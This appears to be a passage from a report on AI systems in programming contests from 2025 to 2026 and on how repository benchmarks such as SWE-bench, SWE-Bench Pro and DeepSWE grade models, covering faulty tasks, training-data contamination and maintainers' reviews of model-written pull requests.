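Other groups' simulations make different choices, which greatly affect the ratings. Quan and colleagues allow eight attempts and assume that the model submits everything in the first minute, the assumption raoxj worried about. In *When Elo Lies* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues varied the conditions for five models. Submitting the failed programs before the correct one, instead of after it, lowered a rating by up to 394 points. Moving to a different division changed one model's rating by 1,122 points, and running a model again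 on the same contests changed its average by up to 349. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), one model's estimated rating was above 2,600 in one round and below 1,000 in another, where it solved nothing.

OpenAI reported a rating of 2,719 for o4-mini, a smaller relative of o3, when the model could use tools such as running code. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave a high-effort version one attempt per problem and no tools, and got 2,116. Allowing ten attempts raised a medium-effort version's rating from 1,793 to 2,334, and they guessed that tools explained the remaining gap of about 400 points. That may be too much to attribute to tools, which added 159 and 286 points in OpenAI's figures for two other models. Differences of a hundred points between ratings from separate simulations are best ignored, but the rise from o1 to o3 is over a thousand points under one team's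 method, which is too large to dismiss as noise.

### The same models on software work

El-Kishky and colleagues also used two benchmarks closer to professional programming. HackerRank Astra consists of 65 projects, many of them for web applications, that require the model to work across several files. It provides no public tests, so a system cannot filter its answers as AlphaCode did. SWE-bench Verified takes real issues from public repositories and uses tests to grade the model's repairs. Human reviewers had removed tasks with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

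The gains below are in rating points for Codeforces and percentage points for the software tests. o1-preview was an early version of o1.

| Change of model | Codeforces | Astra, solved at first attempt | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | +450 | +10 | +8 |
| o1-preview to o1 | +415 | +3 | About +8 |
| o1 to o3 | +1,051 | Not reported | +23 |

o1 completed 63.9% of the Astra projects at the first attempt. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 solved 69.1% of the SWE-bench tasks in the company's tests, with a Codeforces rating of 2,706. Newer models have since left these scores behind, but the pattern is still interesting, because every step that improved contest results also improved software results.

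OpenAI has not disclosed what it trained the models on, so we cannot conclude that practice on contest problems made them better software engineers. If the training included repository tasks as well as contests, each skill may have improved through its own practice. Some of what o3 does in a repository is not something a contest would teach, because contest problems have no files to search. The OpenAI researcher Wenda Li, also quoted by R&D World, describes it listing files, opening them and searching for the relevant code with ordinary terminal commands, and OpenAI says that it trained the released model to use tools through reinforcement learning. Another possibility is that more computation, and practice on mathematics and science, improved a general ability to reason that both kinds of work need.

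From o1-preview to o1, the contest rating rose by 415 points and the Astra score by only 3. Nobody knows how many Astra points a rating point should be worth, so these gains don't show how much of the contest improvement carried over to software engineering. Comparing o1 with o1-ioi would have been much more informative, because o1-ioi is o1 with extra training aimed at programming problems. Any difference between them on Astra or SWE-bench could be attributed, at least roughly, to that training. El-Kishky and colleagues report neither test for o1-ioi.

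o1-ioi was specialized for the informatics olympiad, but o3 beat it there and was also much better than o1 at repairing repositories. This counts against the idea that a model must become a narrow specialist to reach elite level in contests. It is also mildly discouraging for anyone hoping to get elite contest skill from a system that can do little else. OpenAI's strongest contest model of early 2025 was a general one, and the company had no need to build an equally good narrow one.

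## How AI overtook human finalists in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI calculated o3's rating from rounds that were already over. From mid-2025, AI companies entered live contests, where the problems were new to everyone.

Shortly before that, models still seemed unable to solve the hardest problems. In June 2025 Zheng and colleagues published results on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of 584 problems from Codeforces, ICPC contests and informatics olympiads. A problem's rating is the rating of a contestant with an even chance of solving it. The team classed problems rated up to 2,000 as easy, those up to 3,000 as medium and the rest as hard. With one attempt per problem and no tools, the best model, o4-mini, solved 83.1% of the easy problems and 53.5% of the medium ones. No model tested solved any of the hard ones. In OpenAI's simulation, o3 had solved some problems at that level, but with more than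 a thousand attempts at each.

The team included olympiad medallists, who found that models did well when a known technique or a long derivation led to the answer, and badly when the answer depended on spotting something. In one example, two players take turns painting over pairs of neighbouring red and blue cells until one of them cannot move, and the program must say who wins. If there are as many red cells as blue, the contestant has to work out small cases by brute force and notice a pattern that repeats every 34 cells. The program then takes about twenty lines. A model that can run code can compute the small cases quickly, but these tests did not allow models to run code.

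Zheng and colleagues concluded that strong contest results came mostly from accurate coding and tools, and that models were still well short of human grandmasters. This was soon out of date. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) found that the language model GLM-5.2 solved 83.8% of LiveCodeBench Pro at the first attempt. That figure combines all levels of difficulty, so it doesn't show how many hard problems the model solved. The live contests better show what AI could do with the hardest problems.

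### Three contests in 2025

An OpenAI model narrowly lost the heuristic division of the 2025 AtCoder World Tour Finals. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites about a dozen of the world's best contestants to the finals in Tokyo each year. In the heuristic division, contestants work on a single problem with no feasible perfect answer, and the highest score wins. The model ran on its own for ten hours under the human contestants' rules, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*.

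The model led for most of the contest, but Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho, overtook it. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) gives his final score as 1,812,272,558,909 and the model's as 1,654,675,725,406, a margin of about 9.5%. Dębiak, who once worked for OpenAI, had apparently hardly slept during three days of contests, according to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025). The model beat all the other finalists. It did not enter the algorithm division, where problems have exact answers, because OpenAI's models were not yet good enough, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

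At that summer's informatics olympiad, an OpenAI system finished sixth against 330 human contestants. The Decoder reported that it competed online with the same time limit and 50 submissions per problem. A year earlier, o1-ioi had finished in the 49th percentile.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attempted the ICPC World Finals in Baku, where 139 university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12, while the best human team solved 11. According to an OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison, the system's first submission was correct on 11 problems, and the hardest problem took nine submissions. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think started ten minutes late and solved ten problems, eight of them within 45 minutes, which would have placed it second among the university teams.

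*Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) describes how Gemini solved Problem C, which none of the university teams solved. The task was to find the settings for a network of ducts that would fill a set of connected reservoirs with liquid as quickly as possible. Each duct could be open, closed or partly open, so there were infinitely many settings.

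Gemini had a solution within half an hour. It gave every reservoir a priority value. For any fixed set of priorities, dynamic programming, a standard technique, finds the best duct settings by building them up from smaller parts of the network. The minimax theorem, a result from game theory, then lets the program search for the priorities that constrain the flow most, instead of searching the settings directly. These priorities are easy to find because they lie at the bottom of a bowl-shaped curve. The program compares two points on the curve and discards the third of the range that cannot contain the lowest point. Forty comparisons narrow the range to less than a ten-millionth of its original width.

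### Open answers and a closed objective

In December 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI won AHC058, one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests, with its ALE-Agent system. The contest lasted four hours and had 804 human participants. Contestants' programs had to plan 500 steps of production with machines that make apples, machines that build those machines, and so on. An upgrade uses resources now and raises production later, so a program has to upgrade early and stop at the right time. Even with only ten choices at each step, there would be 10⁵⁰⁰ possible plans. No program can check them all, and contestants don't have to find the best one.

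ALE-Agent's program first built a plan by taking whatever looked best at each step. It then improved the plan by simulated annealing, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. Simulated annealing also accepts some changes that make the plan worse, though fewer as time runs out, to avoid getting stuck on a mediocre plan that no small change improves. The problem setters had expected contestants to use some combination of these two stages. But ALE-Agent also gave value to machines that were not running yet, and it sometimes rebuilt large parts of the plan at once. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees these contests, thinks the rebuilding gave it the advantage, since small changes rarely switch a plan from one main investment to another.

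Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected language models to struggle with it. After reading the logs, Nochide still thought people were better at the first stage and attributed the win to an overwhelming amount of trial and error combined with the models' reasoning. The win was not typical of ALE-Agent, whose results over many contests gave it a rating that would rank 66th among active users. It had placed 21st out of 1,000 in a contest in May 2025, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*.

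A heuristic contest meets all five conditions for a closed task, although it allows countless different answers and so looks more like real engineering than the longest-run problem does. The statement includes the scoring formula, so everyone knows what counts as a better answer, and the judge applies the formula automatically. The organisers also limit what contestants gain by tuning a program to the tests used during the contest. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, the ranking during the contest is provisional, and afterwards the judge runs each contestant's last valid submission on new inputs.

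The slow export could also become a heuristic problem. Someone would have to write a formula that, for example, deducts one point for every second a customer waits and ten for every gigabyte of memory the server uses. A system like ALE-Agent could then try thousands of designs. But the firm would first have to decide how many seconds of waiting should count the same as a gigabyte of memory, and how many points to deduct for emailing a link to financial records. Those decisions were the hard part of the original task, and in a heuristic contest the organizers make them before anyone starts.

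### The 2026 finals

In July 2026 OpenAI won both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals. The heuristic contest came first and lasted two days. The organisers had chosen a problem designed to help people do well, but Dębiak wrote that OpenAI had "completely demolished human competitors". Scores in heuristic contests are hard to turn into a measure of skill, but when Understanding AI asked, Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the AI's score.

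The algorithm contest the next day had five problems and lasted seven hours. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists 900 points each for problems A and B, 1,500 for C, and 2,500 each for D and E. OpenAI's system solved all five and scored 8,300. The best human contestant scored 4,300, which is the total for A, B and D.

OpenAI's system took much longer on D and E than on the other problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that after two hours it had failed several times on both. At that point, no human contestant had solved more than one problem. The system solved D after about three hours and E later. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works at OpenAI, said these two were much harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen. In tests on earlier contests, the system had usually solved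 everything in under an hour. Minaiev also said that six months earlier OpenAI could not have solved most of the 2026 problems.

Dębiak saw the slow progress on D as a change in what AI could do, because earlier systems either found a solution quickly or got nowhere. The results also suggest that people and AI find different problems hard. No human contestant solved C, but OpenAI's system solved it about as quickly as A and B. D held the system up for three hours, though at least one person solved it.

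A month later, an AI system also beat the best human score at the informatics olympiad. Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA ran their system on the 2026 problems during the contest, before the organisers made them public. It scored 535.4 out of 600 as an unofficial entry. The best of the nearly 400 human contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). The gold medal threshold was 361.12.

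NVIDIA's system made its 50 submissions per problem in five rounds of ten. In each of the first four rounds, the model wrote 200 programs and the system submitted ten that differed from one another. The system then gave the model some of the earlier programs, with their scores on each subtask, and prompted it to write better ones. In the last round, the model wrote 1,000 programs, and the system ran them on generated inputs to choose the final ten.

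This procedure depends heavily on how much the judge reveals. On the 2025 olympiad problems, an earlier version of the system averaged 343.9 points after one round and 502.0 after five. On the 2025 ICPC problems, where the judge gives no partial credit, the average rose only from 9.0 to 9.6 problems solved.

The margin over Xu was too small to guarantee a win every time. After the contest, Ficek and colleagues ran the standard version of the procedure, without the enlarged last round, five more times. The scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the worst run would have finished just behind Xu.

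The 2026 ICPC World Finals have not taken place yet. They were due in Dubai in November, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD CS Team Wins ICPC Silver, Extends Medal Streak*, but ICPC now gives the dates as 4 to 9 April 2027.

### What the systems had

Most of these systems used general-purpose models. Several had a fairly simple harness, the software that runs a model's code and manages its attempts.

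| Contest | Model | Tools and harness |
|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | Specially adapted OpenAI model | Ran on its own for ten hours |
| Informatics olympiad, 2025 | Several general-purpose OpenAI models | Another model and a simple rule chose the submissions |
| ICPC finals, 2025 (OpenAI) | GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model | Code execution, no internet; the experimental model chose the submissions |
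| ICPC finals, 2025 (Google DeepMind) | Advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Several agents ran code and built on one another's attempts |
| AHC058, 2025 | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | Sakana AI's harness, with expert knowledge of optimisation built in |
| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | OpenAI model comparable to GPT-5.6 | Small harness, no internet |
| Informatics olympiad, 2026 | NVIDIA model trained for contests | Code execution, no internet, large-scale sampling |

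A system that can run code can test its own programs, as o3 did. Human contestants can do the same, so this is not an unfair advantage.

NVIDIA's model was the most clearly specialized. The team started from a general model and trained it on contest solutions written by GLM-5.2. With one attempt per problem, this training raised the model's score on the 2025 olympiad from 45.5% of the points to 59.4%, still below GLM-5.2's 66.0%. NVIDIA's model beat Xu by using many more attempts and feedback from the judge.

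### How equal the contests were

The main evidence that AI is superhuman at programming contests comes from the 2026 AtCoder finals. The olympiad and the ICPC are for students, but AtCoder's finalists are among the best in the world at any age. OpenAI's system beat them at both kinds of contest, with the same problems and time limits. A contest with five problems is a small sample, but the system's results on earlier contests make luck an unlikely explanation.

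However, the rules did not equalise computing power. An ICPC team of three people shares one computer. NVIDIA used up to 760 of its GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and its procedure allowed for 1,800 programs per problem. In NVIDIA's tests, the model wrote about 84,000 tokens per attempt, where a token is a word or part of one. At that length, 1,800 attempts would use about 150 million tokens per problem. Ficek and colleagues therefore describe the result as a comparison under equal time and submission limits, but not equal resources.

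A time limit restricts people much more than it restricts AI. A contestant in a five-hour session can think for only five hours, but a company can use more chips to run more attempts at the same time. NVIDIA compressed its model so that each chip produced 3.7 times as much text, although the compressed model scored 6.6 percentage points lower on a single attempt. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's 2026 AtCoder entry used a small harness to scale up test-time compute.

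More computing power can't replace a good model, though. Ficek and colleagues also trained a much smaller model for contests. Before that training, it scored 272 points on the 2025 olympiad with the best results from 200 attempts combined. Afterward, it averaged 291 with a single attempt.

The contests show that AI systems can solve harder problems than the best people can in the same time, but not whether AI systems or people make better use of a given amount of computation. For someone who wants a problem solved, the price is probably more important. Sakana AI made 4,773 calls to language models during its winning contest and put the total cost at roughly $1,300. That is about $325 for each hour of the contest, a rate a company might well pay a human specialist.

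## SWE-bench and the attempt to grade repository work automatically

Contest organisers write a judge for each problem, but an ordinary bug report comes without one, so researchers who wanted to test AI on real repositories had to get a judge from somewhere else. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) built one from tests that programmers had already written while fixing their own software. AI developers soon reported scores on this benchmark, or on later versions of it, for most major models. The best scores have risen from 2% to above 95%, although the later ones come from an easier selection of tasks. Many of the tasks turned out to be faulty, so it is hard to say how much of the rise reflects better software engineering.

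### From a merged pull request to a graded task

When programmers fix a bug in a well-run project, they usually add a test to the same pull request to keep the bug from returning. The test fails on the old code and passes on the new. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python repositories and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without the rest of each change, and dropped every pull request in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks, or about one pull request in 40.

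Suppose the invoicing program once crashed whenever someone exported a customer with no postal address. A user filed an issue, and a programmer fixed the crash and added a test that exports such a customer. The benchmark would turn this fix into a task.

1. It takes a copy of the repository as it stood just before the fix.
2. The model gets this copy and the text of the issue, but does not see the fix or the new test.
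3. The model produces a patch, which is a list of lines to change.
4. The harness applies the patch and runs the new test, along with older tests that passed both before and after the human fix.
5. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

The older tests catch patches that cure the crash but break something else. The median task has 51 of them.

This procedure meets three of the five conditions for a closed task. The judge is automatic, no customer runs the patched program, and the work ends at the verdict. Whether it meets the other two, a complete statement and all the information needed, depends on what a user happened to write in the issue.

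The tasks also involve much more code than contest problems. On average, an issue has 195 words, and the model must find about 33 lines to change among 438,000. The models of 2023 could not read that much code, so the team used a keyword search to choose which files to show them. When the files had to fit in 27,000 tokens, the search missed every relevant file in almost half the tasks. Anthropic's Claude 2 got the best result, solving 1.96% of the tasks. It still solved only 4.8% when the team gave it the files that the human fix had changed, so finding the right files was only part of the difficulty.

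### A cleaner set of 500 tasks

By August 2024 the best systems, which could search and edit a repository on their own, solved 20% of the tasks. OpenAI suspected that the benchmark understated their ability. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that the company hired 93 Python developers to check 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers on each. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct solution. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three developers found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of them.

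OpenAI chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the remainder and later tested o1 and o3 on them. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these tasks, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. Some of the increase came from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the discarded tasks had been unfair.

Verified is a narrow sample of software work. Brand and Denain (2025) found in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that 87% of its tasks are bug fixes and that almost half come from one project, the web framework Django. The developers who checked the tasks thought an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of them in under an hour. These estimates may be optimistic. When the AI evaluation group METR had engineers try four tasks from the "under 15 minutes" category, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

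Brand and Denain also looked for remaining faults by examining 40 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved. They judged 14 of them invalid and estimated from this that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty, which was too low.

### The audit of Verified

By early 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 59.4% of these tasks had serious faults. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI audited only tasks that were hard for a strong model, so the rate is probably lower among the other 362.

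In about 49 of the 82, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type labels. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the original programmer had invented, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails before the tests start. In another 26, the tests also covered work outside the described task. One pull request had fixed three separate problems with a mathematical function, but the benchmark's description included only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

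OpenAI found contamination too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a new setting called edit_only, which the task description did not specify. The model's chain of thought included the fact that Django had added this setting around version 4.1, and the model implemented it.

To see how common such knowledge was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions word for word. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifying number, reproduced the description and the complete fix. Because GPT-5 had the solutions and could have revealed some of them, OpenAI used another model to check the conversations for leaks. The experiment shows that some of the answers were in the models' training data, but it does not measure how much this raised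 their scores. OpenAI also found signs that models did better on tasks they had been trained on.

Contests largely avoid this problem because the organisers keep the questions secret until the day. A repository task built this way cannot exist until somebody has published the solution, and AI developers train on popular public code. Jimenez and colleagues had pointed out that researchers could keep adding newer tasks, but Verified stayed fixed, and half of its issues date from 2020 or earlier. The repository can also contain the answer, because it stores later changes along with the old code. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes how that research group runs the test, mentions deleting all history after the date of the issue so that models cannot look up the human fix.

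OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

### SWE-Bench Pro

The company Scale AI had designed Pro to be harder and cleaner. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, with human solutions averaging 107 lines across four files. The team published 731 of the tasks, which come from projects with copyleft licences. These licences set conditions on reuse that the team hoped would discourage AI developers from training on the code. Another 276 tasks come from the private code of start-ups, and the team keeps the remaining 858 secret to check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones.

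The team also tried to make the problem statements complete. People rewrote each description and added a list of requirements, based partly on what the tests would check. In one task, the model must make Open Library, an online book catalogue, fetch missing details from Google Books. Under the requirements, the program must log a warning and save nothing if a search returns more than one book. The requirements also include the web address to use and the details to store.

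In a version of the test with a spending limit, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with the added requirements and 8.4% without them. Deng, Da and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that accept only a narrow range of solutions, so about two-thirds of GPT-5's successes depended on being told what the tests would accept.

Scores then rose very quickly, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The first figure matches a result for GPT-5 at medium effort, with a spending limit of $2 per task. At high effort and without the limit, GPT-5 had scored 41.8%, so roughly a third of the 57-point rise came from letting models work longer. The second figure matches the score Anthropic reported for its model Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and is still a large improvement on 41.8%.

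OpenAI also became suspicious enough to audit SWE-bench Pro. An automated filter examined the task descriptions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then ran tests and read the code for the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each. They found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In a separate review, five engineers looked at each of the 286 and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

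### Four kinds of fault

OpenAI sorted the faults into four main kinds. The examples below are invented, and imagine that each task comes from the invoicing program.

| Fault | What the model is asked to do | What the hidden tests check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Add each customer's tax number to the export | That the code has a function called format_tax_id | A correct solution with another function name fails |
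| Underspecified prompt | Let users export invoices between two dates | That entering the dates in the wrong order produces an error | A program that produces an empty file fails |
| Low-coverage tests | Handle customer names that contain commas or quotation marks | A name with a comma | A program that still breaks on quotation marks passes |
| Misleading prompt | List the newest invoices first | That the oldest come first, because the maintainers changed their minds before merging | A program that follows the instructions fails |

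Overly strict tests check how the programmer wrote the solution, while an underspecified prompt omits something the program has to do. These faults and misleading prompts usually make a model look worse than it is, but low-coverage tests make it look better. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the agents' 4.1%.

Mythos 5's score of 80.3% on 731 tasks is about 587 passes. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, so at least 75 of the passes were on broken tasks, even if Mythos 5 solved every sound one. That minimum is 56 using the agents' count of broken tasks and 105 using the engineers' count.

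If Mythos 5 instead passed all 219 broken tasks, it solved only 368 of the 512 sound ones, or 72%. Its public score could therefore reflect anything from 72% to 100% on the sound tasks. Either result would be impressive, but the range is wide for a test that companies use to compare models a few points apart. The comparisons are somewhat more reliable than the range suggests, because every model faces the same broken tasks.

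Verified has 82 faulty tasks and at most 418 sound ones, but the 95.5% that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5 comes to about 478 passes. At least 60 of those must be on tasks that OpenAI had described as extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person. Low test coverage explains little here, because nearly all the faults OpenAI found in Verified make the tests too demanding. The model may have remembered the answers from training, or it may have guessed some of them from the style of the surrounding code, as a programmer who knew the project well might. An employer would want only the second ability, and the score can't be used to distinguish it from memorization.

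### Tests that record a conversation

OpenAI attributes the faults to the source of the material. People wrote the issues and pull requests to collaborate, often through long discussions between contributors and maintainers. They didn't intend the issues to be self-contained problems, and they wrote each test to check one particular change, not to define every acceptable solution.

A contest author decides what the program must do, writes that down, and then makes tests to match. In a repository, the issue comes first, often from a user who does not know what the solution should be. People then discuss it, a programmer writes some code, and the test is based on what that code does. The test can therefore depend on decisions that nobody had made when the issue was written.

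An example from OpenAI's first review, in 2024, shows how this happens. A user reported that a function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored one of its settings, and asked whether they were missing something. The obvious repair is to make the setting work, but the maintainers decided to phase it out and agreed on the wording of a warning to users while reviewing the pull request. The hidden test requires that warning, word for word. A human contributor who had made the obvious repair would have learned of the decision from a comment and changed the code in a few minutes, whereas a model that makes the same repair gets no comment and fails the task.

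The slow export would make a bad benchmark task for the same reason. If the firm decided to prepare the file in the background and email a link, the tests from the firm's pull request would check that the program sends an email. A model that read "export is slow for some users" and cut the export time to two seconds would fail those tests.

Somebody could rewrite the issue to specify that the program should send an email, and Pro's requirements add this kind of detail to its tasks. The tests would then be fair, but whoever wrote the requirement would already have made the hard choice, as the organisers of a heuristic contest do when they write the scoring formula. Deng, Da and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that they test whether a model can carry out a change after receiving detailed instructions, and that resolving ambiguity is a different ability.

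### Tasks written for the purpose

These faults don't prove that automatic grading of repository work has to fail, because most of them come from reusing old pull requests. A benchmark's authors could instead write new tasks with fair tests and no published solutions, as OpenAI recommends. The company Datacurve has tried this with DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks set in 91 active open-source repositories. Epoch AI explains that the tasks were written from scratch and the solutions were never submitted to the projects, so models could not have seen them in the projects' public history. Each task has a hand-written checker that tests what the program does, regardless of how the code is organised, so a solution should not fail because a function has an unexpected name.

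The tasks are also bigger. Datacurve puts the average reference solution at 668 lines, about six times as long as Pro's. It also audited Pro's graders and found that they accepted 8% of wrong solutions and rejected 25% of right ones, if its "false positives" and "false negatives" have their usual meanings. VentureBeat reports wrong verdicts on roughly a third of the attempts reviewed. Datacurve is promoting a rival product, and it describes Pro's tasks as single-file changes although their solutions touch four files on average. But OpenAI, which had recommended Pro, reached a similar conclusion about how much of Pro was broken.

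Models do well on DeepSWE. In June 2026 the best score in Datacurve's release notes, *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), was 70%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The highest scores listed in LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* for four leading developers are now:

| Model | Developer | DeepSWE v1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 79.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | 77.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 74.3% |
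| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 74.1% |

InfoQ (2026) gives the same figure for GPT-6 Astra in its report on the model's launch. The overall level of the four scores matters more than their order, since the gap between first and last is five or six tasks and the developers did not all use the same set-up. These models usually succeed, without help, at changes hundreds of lines long in code they did not write, and contamination is a much less likely explanation than it was for Verified. This is strong evidence against the view that high scores on SWE-bench came only from memorised answers and lenient tests.

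Scores on better-constructed benchmarks are still hard to interpret, though. On Pro, Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 by 80% to 58.6%, according to Anthropic. On DeepSWE the same two models scored 70% and 67%, with margins of error of four and six points. DeepSWE therefore separates this pair less clearly than Pro does, although Datacurve advertises it as separating the leading models more clearly than older benchmarks. Pro's faulty tasks may have favoured Fable 5, or the difference may come from the two companies' harnesses and settings.

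DeepSWE also needs maintenance. Version 1.1 removed some tests that gave inconsistent results and repaired tasks affected by changes in outside software, although the scores barely changed. The protection against contamination may not last, because the public package, Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, includes the hidden tests and a reference solution for every task. Researchers need these to run and check the benchmark, but the next models could be trained on them.

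So careful authors can fix most of what was wrong with SWE-bench, but this takes a lot of expert work that they will have to repeat. The resulting tasks are closer to contest problems, except that they take place in a large repository. For the slow export, they might ask for the same file as before, produced within five seconds for 50,000 invoices and using no more than a gigabyte of memory. A model that can meet such a request is very useful, even if a maintainer might still object to the code.

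Some evidence suggests that work inside companies remains harder. When Pro came out, the best model solved only 17.8% of the tasks from start-ups' private code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses code licensed from companies. Its tasks include calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system, and a model has to work out each company's own rules. The best result in September 2026 was 38.8%, for Claude Fable 5.1. But the benchmark has only ten tasks, and eight attempts at each do not make up for that. If two or three of the ten had tests as strict as those in Verified, much of the gap between Real-SWE and DeepSWE could come from the grading.

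## What maintainers and large projects show about repository work

The tests in a benchmark such as DeepSWE check what a program does. Maintainers also care how the code is written, because somebody will have to read and change it later. In March 2026 METR published a study that measured how far these two standards differ.

### A study with working maintainers

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests that GPT-5 and four Claude models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The oldest model dates from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025.

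The maintainers reviewed each pull request on GitHub, in a private copy of the repository as it stood at the time of the issue. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written it. They either accepted it or asked for changes, and gave their main reason. They couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, so METR told them that the code had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the models to write any.

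Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR measured how often maintainers accept code that is good enough to merge. It mixed in 47 human pull requests that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept a model's code on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because all the human solutions pass the tests.

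On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates after adjusting for maintainers' inconsistency, and 34.9 points higher without the adjustment. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. So even with the adjustment, maintainers would reject about four in ten of the solutions that pass the tests, though METR describes the share as roughly half.

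The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, even though the review was blind. The human pull requests had already been reviewed once, and their authors could revise them in response to comments, but each model got one attempt and no feedback. The maintainers might also have recognised some of the human solutions, because these are in their own projects' code. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standard, and thinks that better instructions could fix many of the problems.

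METR also assumed that maintainers would reject anything that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 failing pull requests and found a good solution among them for only 1 of 27 tasks. OpenAI's audit of Verified found overly strict tests far more often among the tasks that o3 struggled with, so the assumption may have lowered the models' scores.

The gap looks bigger when expressed as time. METR estimated how long a task takes a person at the point where a model succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when tests judged success and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. Few Verified tasks are long enough to make these estimates precise, so METR trusts only the finding that the tests give a much higher figure.

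The evidence on whether the gap was growing is weak. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than adjusted acceptance (standard error 5.5). Among models that were the best available when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), and for scikit-learn alone it is negative. The study is also weak evidence about current models, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more than a year old.

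### What maintainers object to

The maintainers rejected some solutions because they did not fix the issue or broke something else, and the tests had missed these problems. Other rejected solutions worked but had poor code quality, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

Claude Opus 4 got hardly more solutions accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected solutions passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models, so better quality did not follow automatically from the ability to write working code.

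METR's earlier *Research Update* (August 2025) reports a smaller comparison on harder tasks. It covers 18 issues from two large, mature projects. The human solutions averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the March 2026 sample. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its attempts in detail and judged that none could be merged without changes.

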